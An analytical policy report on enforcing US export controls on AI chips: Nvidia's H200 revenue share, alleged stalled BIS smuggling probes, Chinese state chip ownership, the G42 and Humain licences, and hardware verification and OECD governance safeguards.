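Peters told a House committee that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China by 24 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Some business seems to have followed. Devdiscourse, a news site, reported in November that Chinese customers had cancelled or delayed orders, which could cost Nvidia billions of dollars. But those orders may not have led to deliveries, and the report did not say which chips the customers had ordered.

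### Does the money reward approval?

The case against the revenue share is simple. If BIS refuses a sale worth *S*, the government receives nothing, and if BIS approves it, the government receives

*r* × *S*

where *r* is its share of the revenue. An ordinary shareholder gains less from the same sale. With a fraction *s* of the company's shares and a profit margin of *m*, its gain is about

*s* × *m* × *S*

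If Nvidia sells $1 billion of H200s at a profit of $500 million, the government's 25 percent cut of the revenue is $250 million. If the government instead owned 8.6 percent of Nvidia, as it does of Intel, its share of the profit would be $43 million. The revenue share therefore gives the government nearly six times the financial incentive to approve the sale.

If Nvidia sold 100,000 H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 each, the tariff would bring in $750 million, two and a half times Seagate's fine. Location verification might reduce this revenue, because Chinese customers who feared being tracked might buy fewer chips.

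The strict terms suggest that officials did not simply chase revenue. The cap, the tests and the supply conditions all reduce what the government can collect, and Trump kept Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips off the list. The lack of sales by February is weaker evidence, because Beijing's reluctance can also explain it. The number of applications that BIS refused, and its reasons, would be more informative.

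The revenue share could even give the government a reason to fight smuggling. It collects no tariff on smuggled chips, and a Chinese company that can get smuggled Blackwells has less reason to buy licensed H200s. A government that wanted to maximize its income would license generously and pursue smugglers hard, much as customs officers pursue cigarette smugglers. Some Commerce staff allege that the department held back smuggling investigations. If it did, the revenue share doesn't obviously explain why, unless officials were afraid of upsetting the company paying it.

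### The BIS record in 2025 and 2026

BIS has become much slower at some of its work. Most of the figures come from a letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July. Warren criticizes the administration, but she took several of them from BIS's own annual reports.

| Measure | Earlier | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to process a licence application | 38 days (2023) | 62 days (2025) |
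| Licence applications processed | About 38,000 a year (2019–2023) | 30,500 (2025) |
| Additions to the Entity List | 463 (2022) and 465 (2023) | None from 10 October 2025 to late July 2026 |

The regulations give BIS 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but Warren cites reports that some applications from American companies had been waiting indefinitely. She also cites a Reuters report that BIS had declined to list more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. Her letter contradicts itself on additions to the Entity List, saying there had been none since October 2025 and then asking why there were only four in 2026. The four seem to be regulatory notices of all kinds.

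Slow licensing does not fit the theory that the government wants revenue from exports, because American companies reportedly lost business while they waited for licenses. The government's neglect of the Entity List is more worrying for chip controls, because smugglers can replace a listed shell company with a new one in weeks.

Warren blames the delays partly on staff losses, and reports suggest that Kessler had also been holding up applications to read large numbers of documents. The Commerce Department as a whole had lost about 20 percent of its employees, but Warren had to ask how many had left BIS, so the effect on export enforcement is uncertain. If BIS also lost 20 percent of its staff, that alone could account for a 20 percent drop in applications processed.

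The record on punishing violations looks better. In a joint statement in November 2026, the Departments of Commerce and Justice said that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. They also claimed that export fines had increased eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration.

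The departments did not explain how they calculated this increase. They almost certainly did not compare total fines under each administration, because Seagate alone paid $300 million under Biden, and eighteen times that is $5.4 billion, far more than the known fines under Trump. They may have compared averages or chosen a particular year. BIS has nevertheless punished some companies severely, including Applied Materials.

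### The reports of stalled investigations

The most serious allegations concern investigations into foreign companies suspected of reselling Nvidia chips to China. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), published on 3 December, relies on current and former Commerce staff. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes the CBS report's main findings that dozens of investigations almost stopped in 2025 and that frustrated agents began sending cases to the FBI instead.

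Repocharts' *Lutnick Reportedly Blocked Nvidia Chip Smuggling Probes at Commerce* (2026), a blog post about the CBS report, cites one source who said that officials had "macheted down" 50 or 60 investigations after meetings with Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. Teter reportedly spoke with Kessler several times a day. A spokesperson for Lutnick called the claims "completely false".

Commerce may have blocked investigations even though 17 people were charged, since prosecutors could have charged them in cases that Commerce's agents had passed to the FBI because their own department was blocking them. But agencies often drop weak cases, and an agent whose case was dropped may mistake a disagreement over the evidence for interference. A list of the investigations, with the date and reason for closing each one, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

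The best-documented case is that of Megaspeed, whose premises BIS agents inspected in June 2025. According to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), Teter then emailed the investigators for information about the case and told them that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. Some agents thought that Kessler had broken government procedure and might have tainted the case. The newspaper's sources said the case went to the Justice Department to avoid compromising the investigation.

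Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which compiles press reports and official statements, dates the email to August 2025. It also records details more favourable to Kessler. The agents declined to meet Nvidia, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book" a few hours after they forwarded him the emails. The Commerce Department has used the same phrase to defend itself and says it enforces its rules aggressively. By this account, Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request.

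A criminal case can lead to prison, so a transfer to prosecutors does not by itself suggest leniency. But public progress on the case was then slow. The United States did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection and two weeks after the *Times* report. Singapore said it had asked the United States for help in September 2025 and received little. Asked about Lutnick's role, Trump told a reporter, "He might have delayed it."

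Congress is still investigating. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reports that Democrats want to know whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce influenced the Megaspeed inquiry. The Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### The president and Nvidia's board

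Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, amid questions about his connection with a former Megaspeed executive. Five days later Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the company did not intend to bring him back, but on 23 November the board voted unanimously to do so.

Trump had campaigned publicly for Huang's return all week. He also phoned a board meeting to argue for it, according to a Semafor report cited in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026). The White House confirmed that he was "totally involved". Huang later told senators that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

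Nvidia said that its board had received input from "senior levels of the United States government" and was therefore confident that Huang's return posed no risk to national security. It did not name the officials or explain what they knew. Trump gave a similar assurance in a statement quoted in Lee's *Trump Applauds NVIDIA’s Decision to Reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). He added, citing the attorney general, that the government knew of nothing to suggest Huang had broken the law, according to Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026).

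This assurance complicates enforcement because the attorney general heads the department investigating how Nvidia's chips reached Megaspeed and where they went next. If prosecutors later found evidence against Nvidia or Huang, they would have to contradict their own superior and the president. The assurance came before the investigation had finished, though it may well be accurate, and a Justice Department official repeated it to *Newsweek* on 3 December.

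Trump also had money at stake. Devdiscourse reported that a Reuters review of his financial disclosures found he owned between $11 million and $55 million of Nvidia stock. CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock as he pressed chip giant* (2026) also covered the holding. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5 percent on the day Huang returned, so Trump's holding may have gained between about $3.5 million and $17 million. A White House spokesperson replied that outside financial institutions manage his investments and that neither Trump nor his family can direct them, but this arrangement does not prevent him from knowing that he owns the shares.

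A president's private investments are a different problem from state ownership because the profit goes to the president who made the telephone call, rather than to the government, as a gain on its Intel shares would. Selling the Intel stake would not solve this problem.

Trump also had an economic reason to intervene. PBS News' *Why Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back on top* (2026), an Associated Press report, says he saw little choice because he had staked the country's economic growth on AI. Nvidia gained nearly $1 trillion in market value that day. The government intervened without owning any Nvidia shares. If it had owned 8.6 percent of the company, its stake would have gained as much as $86 billion, giving it another reason to want Huang back.

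The government also influenced the choice of Nvidia's chief executive, something its contract with Intel barely allows it to do at Intel. Presidential pressure can evidently achieve more than a passive stake. Trump used that pressure to restore an executive, but he also told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of its export compliance.

Pressure from Congress, investigators and the press did more for chip controls than state shareholding did. Nvidia had no state shareholder, but by the time Huang testified on 3 December, it had set up a board committee on national security and exports and was looking for a chief compliance officer. Huang told senators that the company had deployed its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but warned that some customers and countries might not accept it.

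### Rival explanations

The worst allegations concern Nvidia's chips, but if the government's shares made Commerce lenient, Intel should be the company it protected. Harm to Nvidia could reduce the value of the government's Intel stake, because Nvidia owns Intel shares and the two companies develop products together. However, this effect would be tiny compared with the stake's usual swings in value.

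The revenue share fits the allegations better, though the dates make it hard to test. In August 2025, the government agreed to take 15 percent of H20 sales and bought into Intel, and Teter emailed the Megaspeed investigators. If most of the disputed investigations had stopped by then, neither the shares nor the revenue could explain why they stopped. AMD would be a useful comparison because it made the same deal, but smugglers are much less interested in its chips.

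Trade diplomacy is the best explanation for the gap in additions to the Entity List. BIS was still adding companies on 9 October 2025, six weeks after the government bought its Intel shares. The additions stopped shortly before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the end of that month and agreed a truce. As part of the truce, BIS suspended its rule on the affiliates of listed companies. A government that wants a trade deal has reason to avoid blacklisting Chinese companies, whether or not it owns shares in chip companies.

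Staff shortages could explain slow licences and neglected cases, but not why senior officials would stop work that agents wanted to continue, as alleged. If they did, personal access to officials seems a more likely cause, since Huang could reach the president directly and Teter could reach Kessler. Lutnick's family finances are also under scrutiny, although no public evidence connects them with any particular investigation.

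Applied Materials provides a rough comparison. The government owned none of its shares and took no cut of its sales, and the same officials who allegedly shielded Nvidia's customers fined the company the legal maximum. One would expect this if financial ties led to leniency. But Applied Materials made the illegal shipments itself, whereas the stalled investigations concerned foreign buyers several steps removed from Nvidia. Such cases are harder to prove and depend on help from other governments, so more of them would fail even under an impartial regulator.

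## State-owned chipmakers and buyers in China and the Gulf

The US government's shares give it little say over the companies that could track AI chips. If state ownership helps enforce controls on these chips, the benefit should be easier to see in China, where the state holds shares at almost every stage of the industry, from chip design to data centres. Gulf states own some of the largest foreign buyers of American AI chips, which raises the question of whether state-owned customers are easier or harder to monitor.

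### The national chip fund

In 2014, the Chinese government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, to build a domestic chip industry. The fund has raised money in three phases, each through a separate company with its own shareholders.

| Phase | Founded | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2014 | About 139 billion yuan |
| Two | 2019 | About 204 billion yuan |
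| Three | 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) |

The third phase of the Big Fund is about as large as the first two together. Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024) describes it as a central part of Beijing's plans for the chip industry. It has 19 shareholders. According to TechNode's *China’s Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024), the finance ministry holds 17.44 percent (about 60 billion yuan) and China Development Bank's investment arm holds 10.47 percent (about 36 billion yuan). The other investors include state-owned banks and firms linked to local governments, according to Fortune (2024). The state therefore supplies most of the money, but through many bodies that may have different aims.

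The fund usually buys minority stakes. In August 2026, 金融界's *起底国家大基金持股* counted 31 mainland-listed companies with links to the fund, including chip designers, foundries, packagers and makers of equipment and materials. One of them, CECport, distributes electronic components, so it has buyers' names and addresses, which foundries usually lack. But for most of the 31, the only stated link is that the fund was among the ten largest shareholders, which can mean a small stake.

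### Who owns SMIC

SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes AI chips for Huawei. Its ownership changed in June 2026, when it bought the 49 percent of its Beijing subsidiary it did not already own. *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026) reports that SMIC paid the five sellers with 547 million new shares worth 40.6 billion yuan ($6 billion). The Big Fund received about two-thirds of the shares.

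After SMIC's asset restructuring, a state telecoms group and its Hong Kong subsidiary, Datang, held 13.50 percent of the company, according to 财联社's *科创板史上最大资产重组案正式收官！中芯国际获大基金入股 大基金成第三大股东* (2026). The Big Fund's first phase and an affiliated company held 6.80 percent, and its second phase held 1.49 percent. These holdings total 21.8 percent, and other state investors own smaller amounts.

The fund ranks third only because the largest registered shareholder is a Hong Kong nominee company, which holds 54.82 percent on behalf of many investors. The half-year report of 中芯国际 (2026), SMIC's Chinese name, lists the nominee first, then Datang, then the fund. SMIC has long told investors that no single shareholder controls it. On paper, then, Beijing has less control over SMIC than Abu Dhabi has over GlobalFoundries.

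Local governments own much of the rest of the industry. Hua Hong, a Shanghai foundry group, finished issuing shares in September 2026 to pay for 97.5 percent of another Shanghai chipmaker, Huali. The deal increased its state parent's stake (Chen's *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake* (2026)). In Wuhan, a state-backed local investor is taking control of the memory maker XMC by buying a 39 percent stake from the parent of YMTC, a larger memory company (DIGITIMES's *YMTC Holdings exits XMC as state-backed Optics Valley investor takes control* (2026)).

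### Influence that does not depend on shares

The Communist Party's influence over companies extends beyond the state's shareholdings. At state-owned companies, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board makes them, and the party or the state chooses the top managers. In 2023 SMIC appointed Liu Xunfeng as chairman. He had previously run a chemical group owned by the city of Shanghai. Private companies must also let party members organize at work, and a 2017 law requires every Chinese organization to assist the intelligence services.

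Huawei, China's most important designer of AI chips, says that its employees own it through a trade union body. No state fund is known to hold its shares. But the government has supported Huawei for years, and foreign governments seldom treat it as independent. A shareholder linked to the Chinese Academy of Sciences held about 16 percent of Cambricon, a smaller designer, at the end of 2024. Even in China, the state's visible stakes are larger in chip factories than in the companies that write firmware for AI chips.

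### What Beijing could order

China could probably build a complete chip-tracking system more easily than any other country. SMIC and the packagers could register each chip, and state telecoms companies, which run many of the country's data centres, could report the chips' locations and users. Huawei would have to write firmware to sign the chips' replies, but a regulator could order that even if the state owned no shares in the company.

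There is no public evidence that Beijing has put location tracking or usage reporting into domestic AI chips, though it might well keep such a feature secret. It also has less reason than Washington to want one, because American controls are meant to keep scarce chips away from certain users, while China has mostly worried about having too few chips at home.

In May 2025, China's industry ministry published a plan to connect the country's data centres. It calls for common identifiers for computing resources, so that customers can find spare capacity and move work between providers. A register of these identifiers could later support usage reporting, because it would show which machines each operator had and how much of their time was free. However, the plan's stated purpose is to use the chips more fully, and a cluster's identifier does not show whether someone has removed chips from it.

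### Corruption and rival cities

The state has had trouble supervising even the people who run its chip fund. In July 2022 China's anti-corruption agency announced investigations into Ding Wenwu, the fund's general manager, and Lu Jun, a former head of the company that managed its investments. Zhao Weiguo, who had chaired the state-backed chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, also came under investigation. In May 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for embezzlement and other crimes.

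If a state struggled to see how its own fund managers were choosing investments, it would find it even harder to learn through them which distributor was selling to a smuggler. But Beijing eventually punished the people involved in these cases far more severely than any ordinary shareholder could, and fear of such punishment might make a manager obey an order about chip tracking. That fear would not ensure that managers reported problems honestly, and might encourage them to hide bad news.

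Local governments add another difficulty, because each wants its own chip factory or computing centre. The best-known failure is Hongxin, a company in Wuhan that announced a chip project worth about 128 billion yuan. It ran out of money before producing anything, and the local government took it over. In July 2025 President Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

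This competition would affect usage reporting. A city that had subsidized a half-empty data centre would have a reason to overstate how much customers used it. An operator with smuggled Nvidia chips would want to leave them out of its report, and a local official who wanted the centre to succeed might not check carefully. The people who have to carry out the state's instruction gain by ignoring it, as at the subsidized power companies that Eaton and Kostka studied.

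### American inspections in China

American officials can visit a Chinese buyer only with Beijing's consent. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, China's commerce ministry arranges the visits and its officials take part. For years, the ministry could hold up BIS visits by not setting a date.

In October 2022 BIS set deadlines for foreign governments to allow its checks on buyers. If a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would begin moving the buyer to its Unverified List, which restricts what exporters may send without extra paperwork. After another 60 days it could start the process for the stricter Entity List. The threat of losing American goods led China's Ministry of Commerce to allow checks that earlier requests had not secured, and that December BIS removed about two dozen Chinese organizations from the Unverified List as a result.

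Private Chinese companies need the same consent, so the obstacle exists without state ownership. When the state also owns the buyer, the official who decides on the visit has another reason to refuse. The US Commerce Department has a similar conflict over Intel, but China's is more severe because no independent court or opposition senator could force its commerce ministry to explain a refusal.

Remote checks would avoid the visit but would still require consent. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign law enforcement agency without official approval. It is unclear whether this covers a chip's signed reply to a server in Singapore, but few Chinese data-centre managers would want to risk breaking the law. Nvidia could make such replies a condition of sale for the H200s it is now allowed to export to China, but Beijing could forbid its companies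 to agree.

The United States also has little leverage over a company such as SMIC once it has cut off the company's supplies. It put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, but BIS cannot inspect SMIC's factories or make it pay a fine, so it has pursued suppliers it can reach, such as Applied Materials. SMIC depends little on American customers. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that China accounted for 90.8 percent of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and the United States for 7.8 percent, or about $250 million. State investors who want a domestic chip industry would probably accept losing the American revenue.

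### The H20 summons

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain security risks in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator asked for documents about possible back doors. It pointed out that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

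The regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either feature. Much of its case rested on what American politicians wanted. Huizenga's Chip Security Act had been before Congress for less than three months and did not apply to any chip then on sale, but it was enough to raise suspicion about the H20.

Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors through which anyone could control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a longer reply that kill switches and hidden access would help hackers and hostile governments. He considered optional software that the owner controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone, acceptable. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, announced four months later, meets that standard because it is optional, but a version that BIS made compulsory would not.

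A denial could not have settled the matter, because Nvidia signs the firmware that runs on its chips and could later add a feature that a chip lacks today. A Chinese buyer would have to trust both the chip it had inspected and every later update, including any that American law might require. The buyer could refuse the updates, but would then miss fixes for security flaws.

On 13 August Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert. The devices were hidden in the packaging or the servers and had nothing to do with the design of the H20. But their use gave Beijing a better argument, because it showed that Washington was willing to track hardware without telling the buyer.

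In the following weeks, officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, especially for government work. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centre projects with any state money had to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

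The order suggests two possible motives, fear of a remote shutdown and a wish to help Huawei. Either would lead the government to start with state-funded data centres, because it relies on them and controls their budgets. The ban covered all foreign AI chips, including any with no alleged tracking feature, which points a little towards industrial policy. So does the continued demand for smuggled Nvidia chips, whose buyers evidently fear a shortage more than they fear being tracked.

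Beijing shut Nvidia out of these projects by controlling the buyers' money. It needed no shares in Nvidia to do so, and its power did not come from its stakes in Chinese chipmakers. The American government also got its way with Intel in 2025 by deciding who would be paid.

### The licences for G42 and Humain

The United States licensed chip sales to G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia on 19 November 2025, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a leading Nvidia product. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS would discuss the details with the companies and monitor their compliance.

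Humain is a subsidiary of the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, according to Salaam Gateway's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE, Saudi*. G42's ownership is mixed. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Its investors include Mubadala and Microsoft. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and received a board seat. The US and UAE governments backed that deal with security assurances, and G42 had already begun removing Chinese equipment and selling Chinese investments to win American trust.

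The department did not publish the conditions for the 2025 licences. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) says the administration has applied many of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule's customer checks through individual deals. Such conditions can be strict, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company has met them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a policy memo that favours building more American computing capacity in the Gulf, raises the option of publishing the requirements.

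Most of what is known about compliance comes from G42. The company calls its system the Regulated Technology Environment, and a press release carried by Medianet (2025) describes it as "approved under" Commerce and BIS guidelines, which is vaguer than saying that BIS inspected it and found it satisfactory. On its website, G42 lists these controls:

- physical and electronic barriers that limit who can reach the chips;
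- background screening and authorization for staff;
- continuous monitoring and logs;
- separation of the regulated machines from other systems.

G42 has also promised features much closer to the controls that Congress is debating. Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* reports that G42 plans to build in geolocation verification and cryptographic tracking. According to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*, the tracking would measure customers' computing use down to the level of tokens, the fragments of text that an AI model processes. G42 offers the design as a model for other countries. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said it could be "unprecedented".

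If the planned system works, it would be one of the most complete combinations of location verification and usage reporting at any AI company. G42 would operate it, however, and an operator's logs are useful to BIS only if BIS can compare them with something the operator does not control, such as a signed reply to an American server or an inspector's count. No inspection results for either company appear to be public, and neither is publicly known to have broken its conditions.

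### Checking 35,000 chips

Confirming where chips are may be the easier half of the problem in the Gulf. Abu Dhabi is about 2,400 km from the nearest part of China. If a server in Abu Dhabi received a chip's signed reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip would be at most 1,500 km away and could not be in China. It could still be in Iran, which is less than 300 km away across the water. Ruling that out would take a much quicker reply or a visit to the site.

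A visit need not involve counting every chip. Suppose *m* of *N* chips are missing and an inspector picks *s* serial numbers at random. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is about

1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)^*s*

If 1,000 of G42's 35,000 chips were missing, checking a sample of 100 would reveal at least one missing chip about 94 percent of the time. If only 100 were missing, the chance would fall to 25 percent. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and one officer with free access could check the sample in a few days.

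Finding out who rents the chips is harder. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that G42's licences were contentious partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. An inspector needs customer records and a way to verify them, but a data centre that works for its own government may have good reasons not to show everything.

### From licences to licence-free access

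In July 2026 BIS gave up much of the control it had just acquired over sales to the UAE. Under the new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The same applies to UAE government agencies and to eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries. The rule does not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain gets no similar exemption.

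The rule gives Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, permanent approval, but this "does not extend to UAE state-owned corporations", which have to apply separately. BIS evidently does not regard a company as trustworthy merely because a friendly government owns it.

G42 and Core42 have approval only until 6 April 2027. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it. The rule does not specify what that would involve. Reincorporating in Delaware would make the companies easier to sue or fine, but if the same Emirati investors kept control, it would do less to change whom the managers answered to.

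The list of approved companies sets no reporting duties for the chips G42 buys without a licence. The conditions on G42's earlier licences may still apply to the chips it bought under them, and the two governments' agreement of May 2025 may contain other conditions. But because G42 no longer has to apply for licences, BIS loses a regular chance to ask for records and refuse the next shipment. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for debate within the administration. The commerce secretary decides on new applicants within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which usually help to review licences, have no stated role.

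Approval does not override BIS's rules about forbidden uses and users, which is an important limit. Morrison Foerster explains that the remote-access rule of November 2026 is also a control on use. If it is one of those rules, G42 would still need a licence to rent Chinese companies significant computing power on chips it had imported under the exemption. Whether the exemption weakens control over Chinese access therefore depends mostly on how well G42 checks its customers and whether BIS looks at the results.

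### Does a state-owned buyer make reporting easier?

State ownership probably makes it easier to agree on reporting. Washington can negotiate with a government that wants many things from it and can commit its company to a settlement. A private cloud provider might refuse to reveal its customers for fear of losing them to a rival, but a state that wants 35,000 chips, weapons and access to American investments can decide that losing some customers is worth it. G42's promises go well beyond what most private operators have offered.

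The same breadth of interests makes an agreement harder to enforce. If a small reseller in Singapore breaks its conditions, BIS can blacklist it with little harm to diplomatic relations, but penalizing G42 would mean a dispute with a royal family and a military partner. The July rule justifies the looser controls by citing the UAE's help against Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States, neither of which affects how well G42 guards its chips. An American official who found chips missing would have to weigh this against all these other interests.

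Senator Warren suspects a more personal reason for leniency. In a statement to Freifeld, she said the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment company that BIS also plans to favour. Her statement does not show that the investment influenced the rule, and the military relationship could explain the rule instead. But the buyer's owner is evidently rich enough to create financial ties with the seller's government on a scale that a private data-centre operator could rarely match.

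A fair test would compare G42 and Humain with private buyers of similar size on how often BIS visited them, how quickly they answered requests for records, and what happened when the records were wrong. Nobody outside the governments can make that comparison while the conditions and inspections stay secret.

### Would foreign buyers believe a state-owned chipmaker?

When a chip reports its location, the regulator must believe the report, and the buyer must believe that the reporting feature does nothing else. If a government partly owns the chipmaker, buyers could be harder to convince, because the government might want to use the feature to spy or to switch off a rival's computers.

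Intel warned investors in August 2025 that its business outside the United States, which supplied 76 percent of its revenue in 2024, could suffer because the American government had become a major shareholder. It said that it might face restrictions such as foreign subsidy laws, and that customers, suppliers and foreign governments might react badly. Intel did not mention back doors or tracking. Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, so the warning shows that Intel's lawyers considered the problem plausible, but it isn't evidence that any customer had left.

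Distrust of Intel's chips would matter most in China, where customers were billed for about 29 percent of its revenue, or $15.5 billion, according to its annual report for 2024. If distrust reduced those sales by a tenth, Intel would lose about $1.6 billion a year. Most of this revenue comes from ordinary processors for computers and servers, which the current draft of the Chip Security Act would not cover. But a tracking feature in Intel's few AI chips could damage the reputation of everything else it sells. SMIC has much less to lose abroad because more than 90 percent of its revenue comes from China.

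Foreign buyers distrusted American chips long before Washington owned any shares in their makers. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how widely American intelligence agencies spied, and later reports described how they had intercepted and altered Cisco's network equipment on its way to customers. China then began to drop American suppliers from some government purchasing lists. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products of the memory maker Micron. In October 2024, ten months before the American government took its stake in Intel, a Chinese cybersecurity association accused the company of building back doors into its products and called for an official review.

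Buyers seem to ask what a government could compel a company to do, and they can learn little about that from who owns its shares. The H20 summons came three weeks before the Intel deal and concerned Nvidia, in which the American government has never held shares. Western governments have likewise kept Huawei out of their telephone networks mainly because Chinese law could force it to help Beijing, although the company says its employees own it.

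The stake may still have made matters slightly worse. A purchasing manager in Germany or India may know that the US government is among Intel's largest owners, but not that an agreement requires the Commerce Department to vote with Intel's board. The stake also gives Chinese officials who want to promote domestic chips a simple new argument. It is unknown whether Intel has lost sales as a result. Comparing its foreign orders with AMD's before and after August 2025 would help, since AMD sells similar processors and has no state shareholder, though Intel's older product problems would make the result harder to interpret.

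### Mechanisms that rivals can inspect

An export control can work without the buyer's trust. BIS must be able to rely on the data a chip reports, but the buyer only has to want the chip enough to accept the check. An agreement between rival states requires more trust, because each side must believe the data from the other's chips and be sure that its own chips are not being used against it. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin at once under such an agreement, with foreign inspectors counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Rerunning a sample of the computing jobs would be harder, because both sides would have to trust the data centre that reran them.

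In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine how rivals might come to trust a security processor attached to each AI chip. They take seriously the suspicion that it could contain hidden weaknesses, and they cite two precedents. People have long suspected the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, of weakening DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, two encryption standards that the United States promoted. Both suspicions arose from the government's role in the design and did not depend on state ownership of a company.

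They describe three ways to build trust:

- Both sides could examine an existing design, preferably an open one whose plans anyone can read. This is the cheapest option, but commercial security chips often have weaker protection than a treaty would need, and a subtle flaw can survive a review.
- Both sides could design a new processor together and justify each choice to the other. A hidden weakness would then be harder to slip in, because someone would have to explain it.
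- Each side could supply its own processor, with every message passing through both. If their outputs differed, the device would lock, so neither side could use a back door in its own part unnoticed.

The third option suits governments that do not trust each other at all. It would cost more, perhaps raising the security overhead in Aarne and Petrie's example from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's price. The part that compares the outputs would also need a protective casing that both sides trusted. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting one side's casing inside the other's.

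The factory needs watching as well, since someone could build a flaw into a sound design. Aarne and Petrie propose that several countries' representatives monitor production, and that laboratories take apart a random sample of the finished devices. If they tested one in every 1,000 and a batch contained 1,000 altered devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63

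A saboteur who altered only ten devices would escape detection 99 times out of 100. Ten chips are too few to train a large model in secret, but one altered chip might be enough to steal a model that the system was supposed to protect.

Tests of this kind would make the manufacturer's ownership matter much less. China could accept a chip from a company partly owned by the US government if Chinese engineers had checked the design, supplied one of the two processors and chosen which samples to open. Without those checks, it would have little reason to accept Nvidia's assurances, even though Nvidia has no state shareholder. Nobody has yet built such a chip, and the governments that would have to agree on it are now telling their own data centres and exporters to avoid each other's hardware.

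## Ways to separate the shareholder from the regulator

A government can protect enforcement from its own financial interests by giving either the shares or the checks to people outside the department that issues export licences. The idea is similar to letting rival governments' own engineers check a chip, which might lead those governments to trust it. Most of the available safeguards predate AI chips, and each leaves some reason to be lenient.

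### The OECD guidelines

The standard advice comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2025), whose guidelines ministers last revised in May 2024, calls for "a clear separation" between a state's work as an owner and its work as a regulator, because a state that does both regulates a market in which it also competes. The guidelines also advise against letting any department that is a customer or main supplier of the company hold the shares. Intel makes chips for the Pentagon, so by that standard the Pentagon would be a poor choice to hold shares in Intel.

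Several other guidelines bear on chip controls:

- The state should not exempt its companies from laws or from their enforcement.
- One body should exercise the state's ownership rights, or at least coordinate the departments that do.
- Officials who sit on a company's board should take no part in regulatory decisions about it.
- The ownership body should publish a report on all the state's companies every year.

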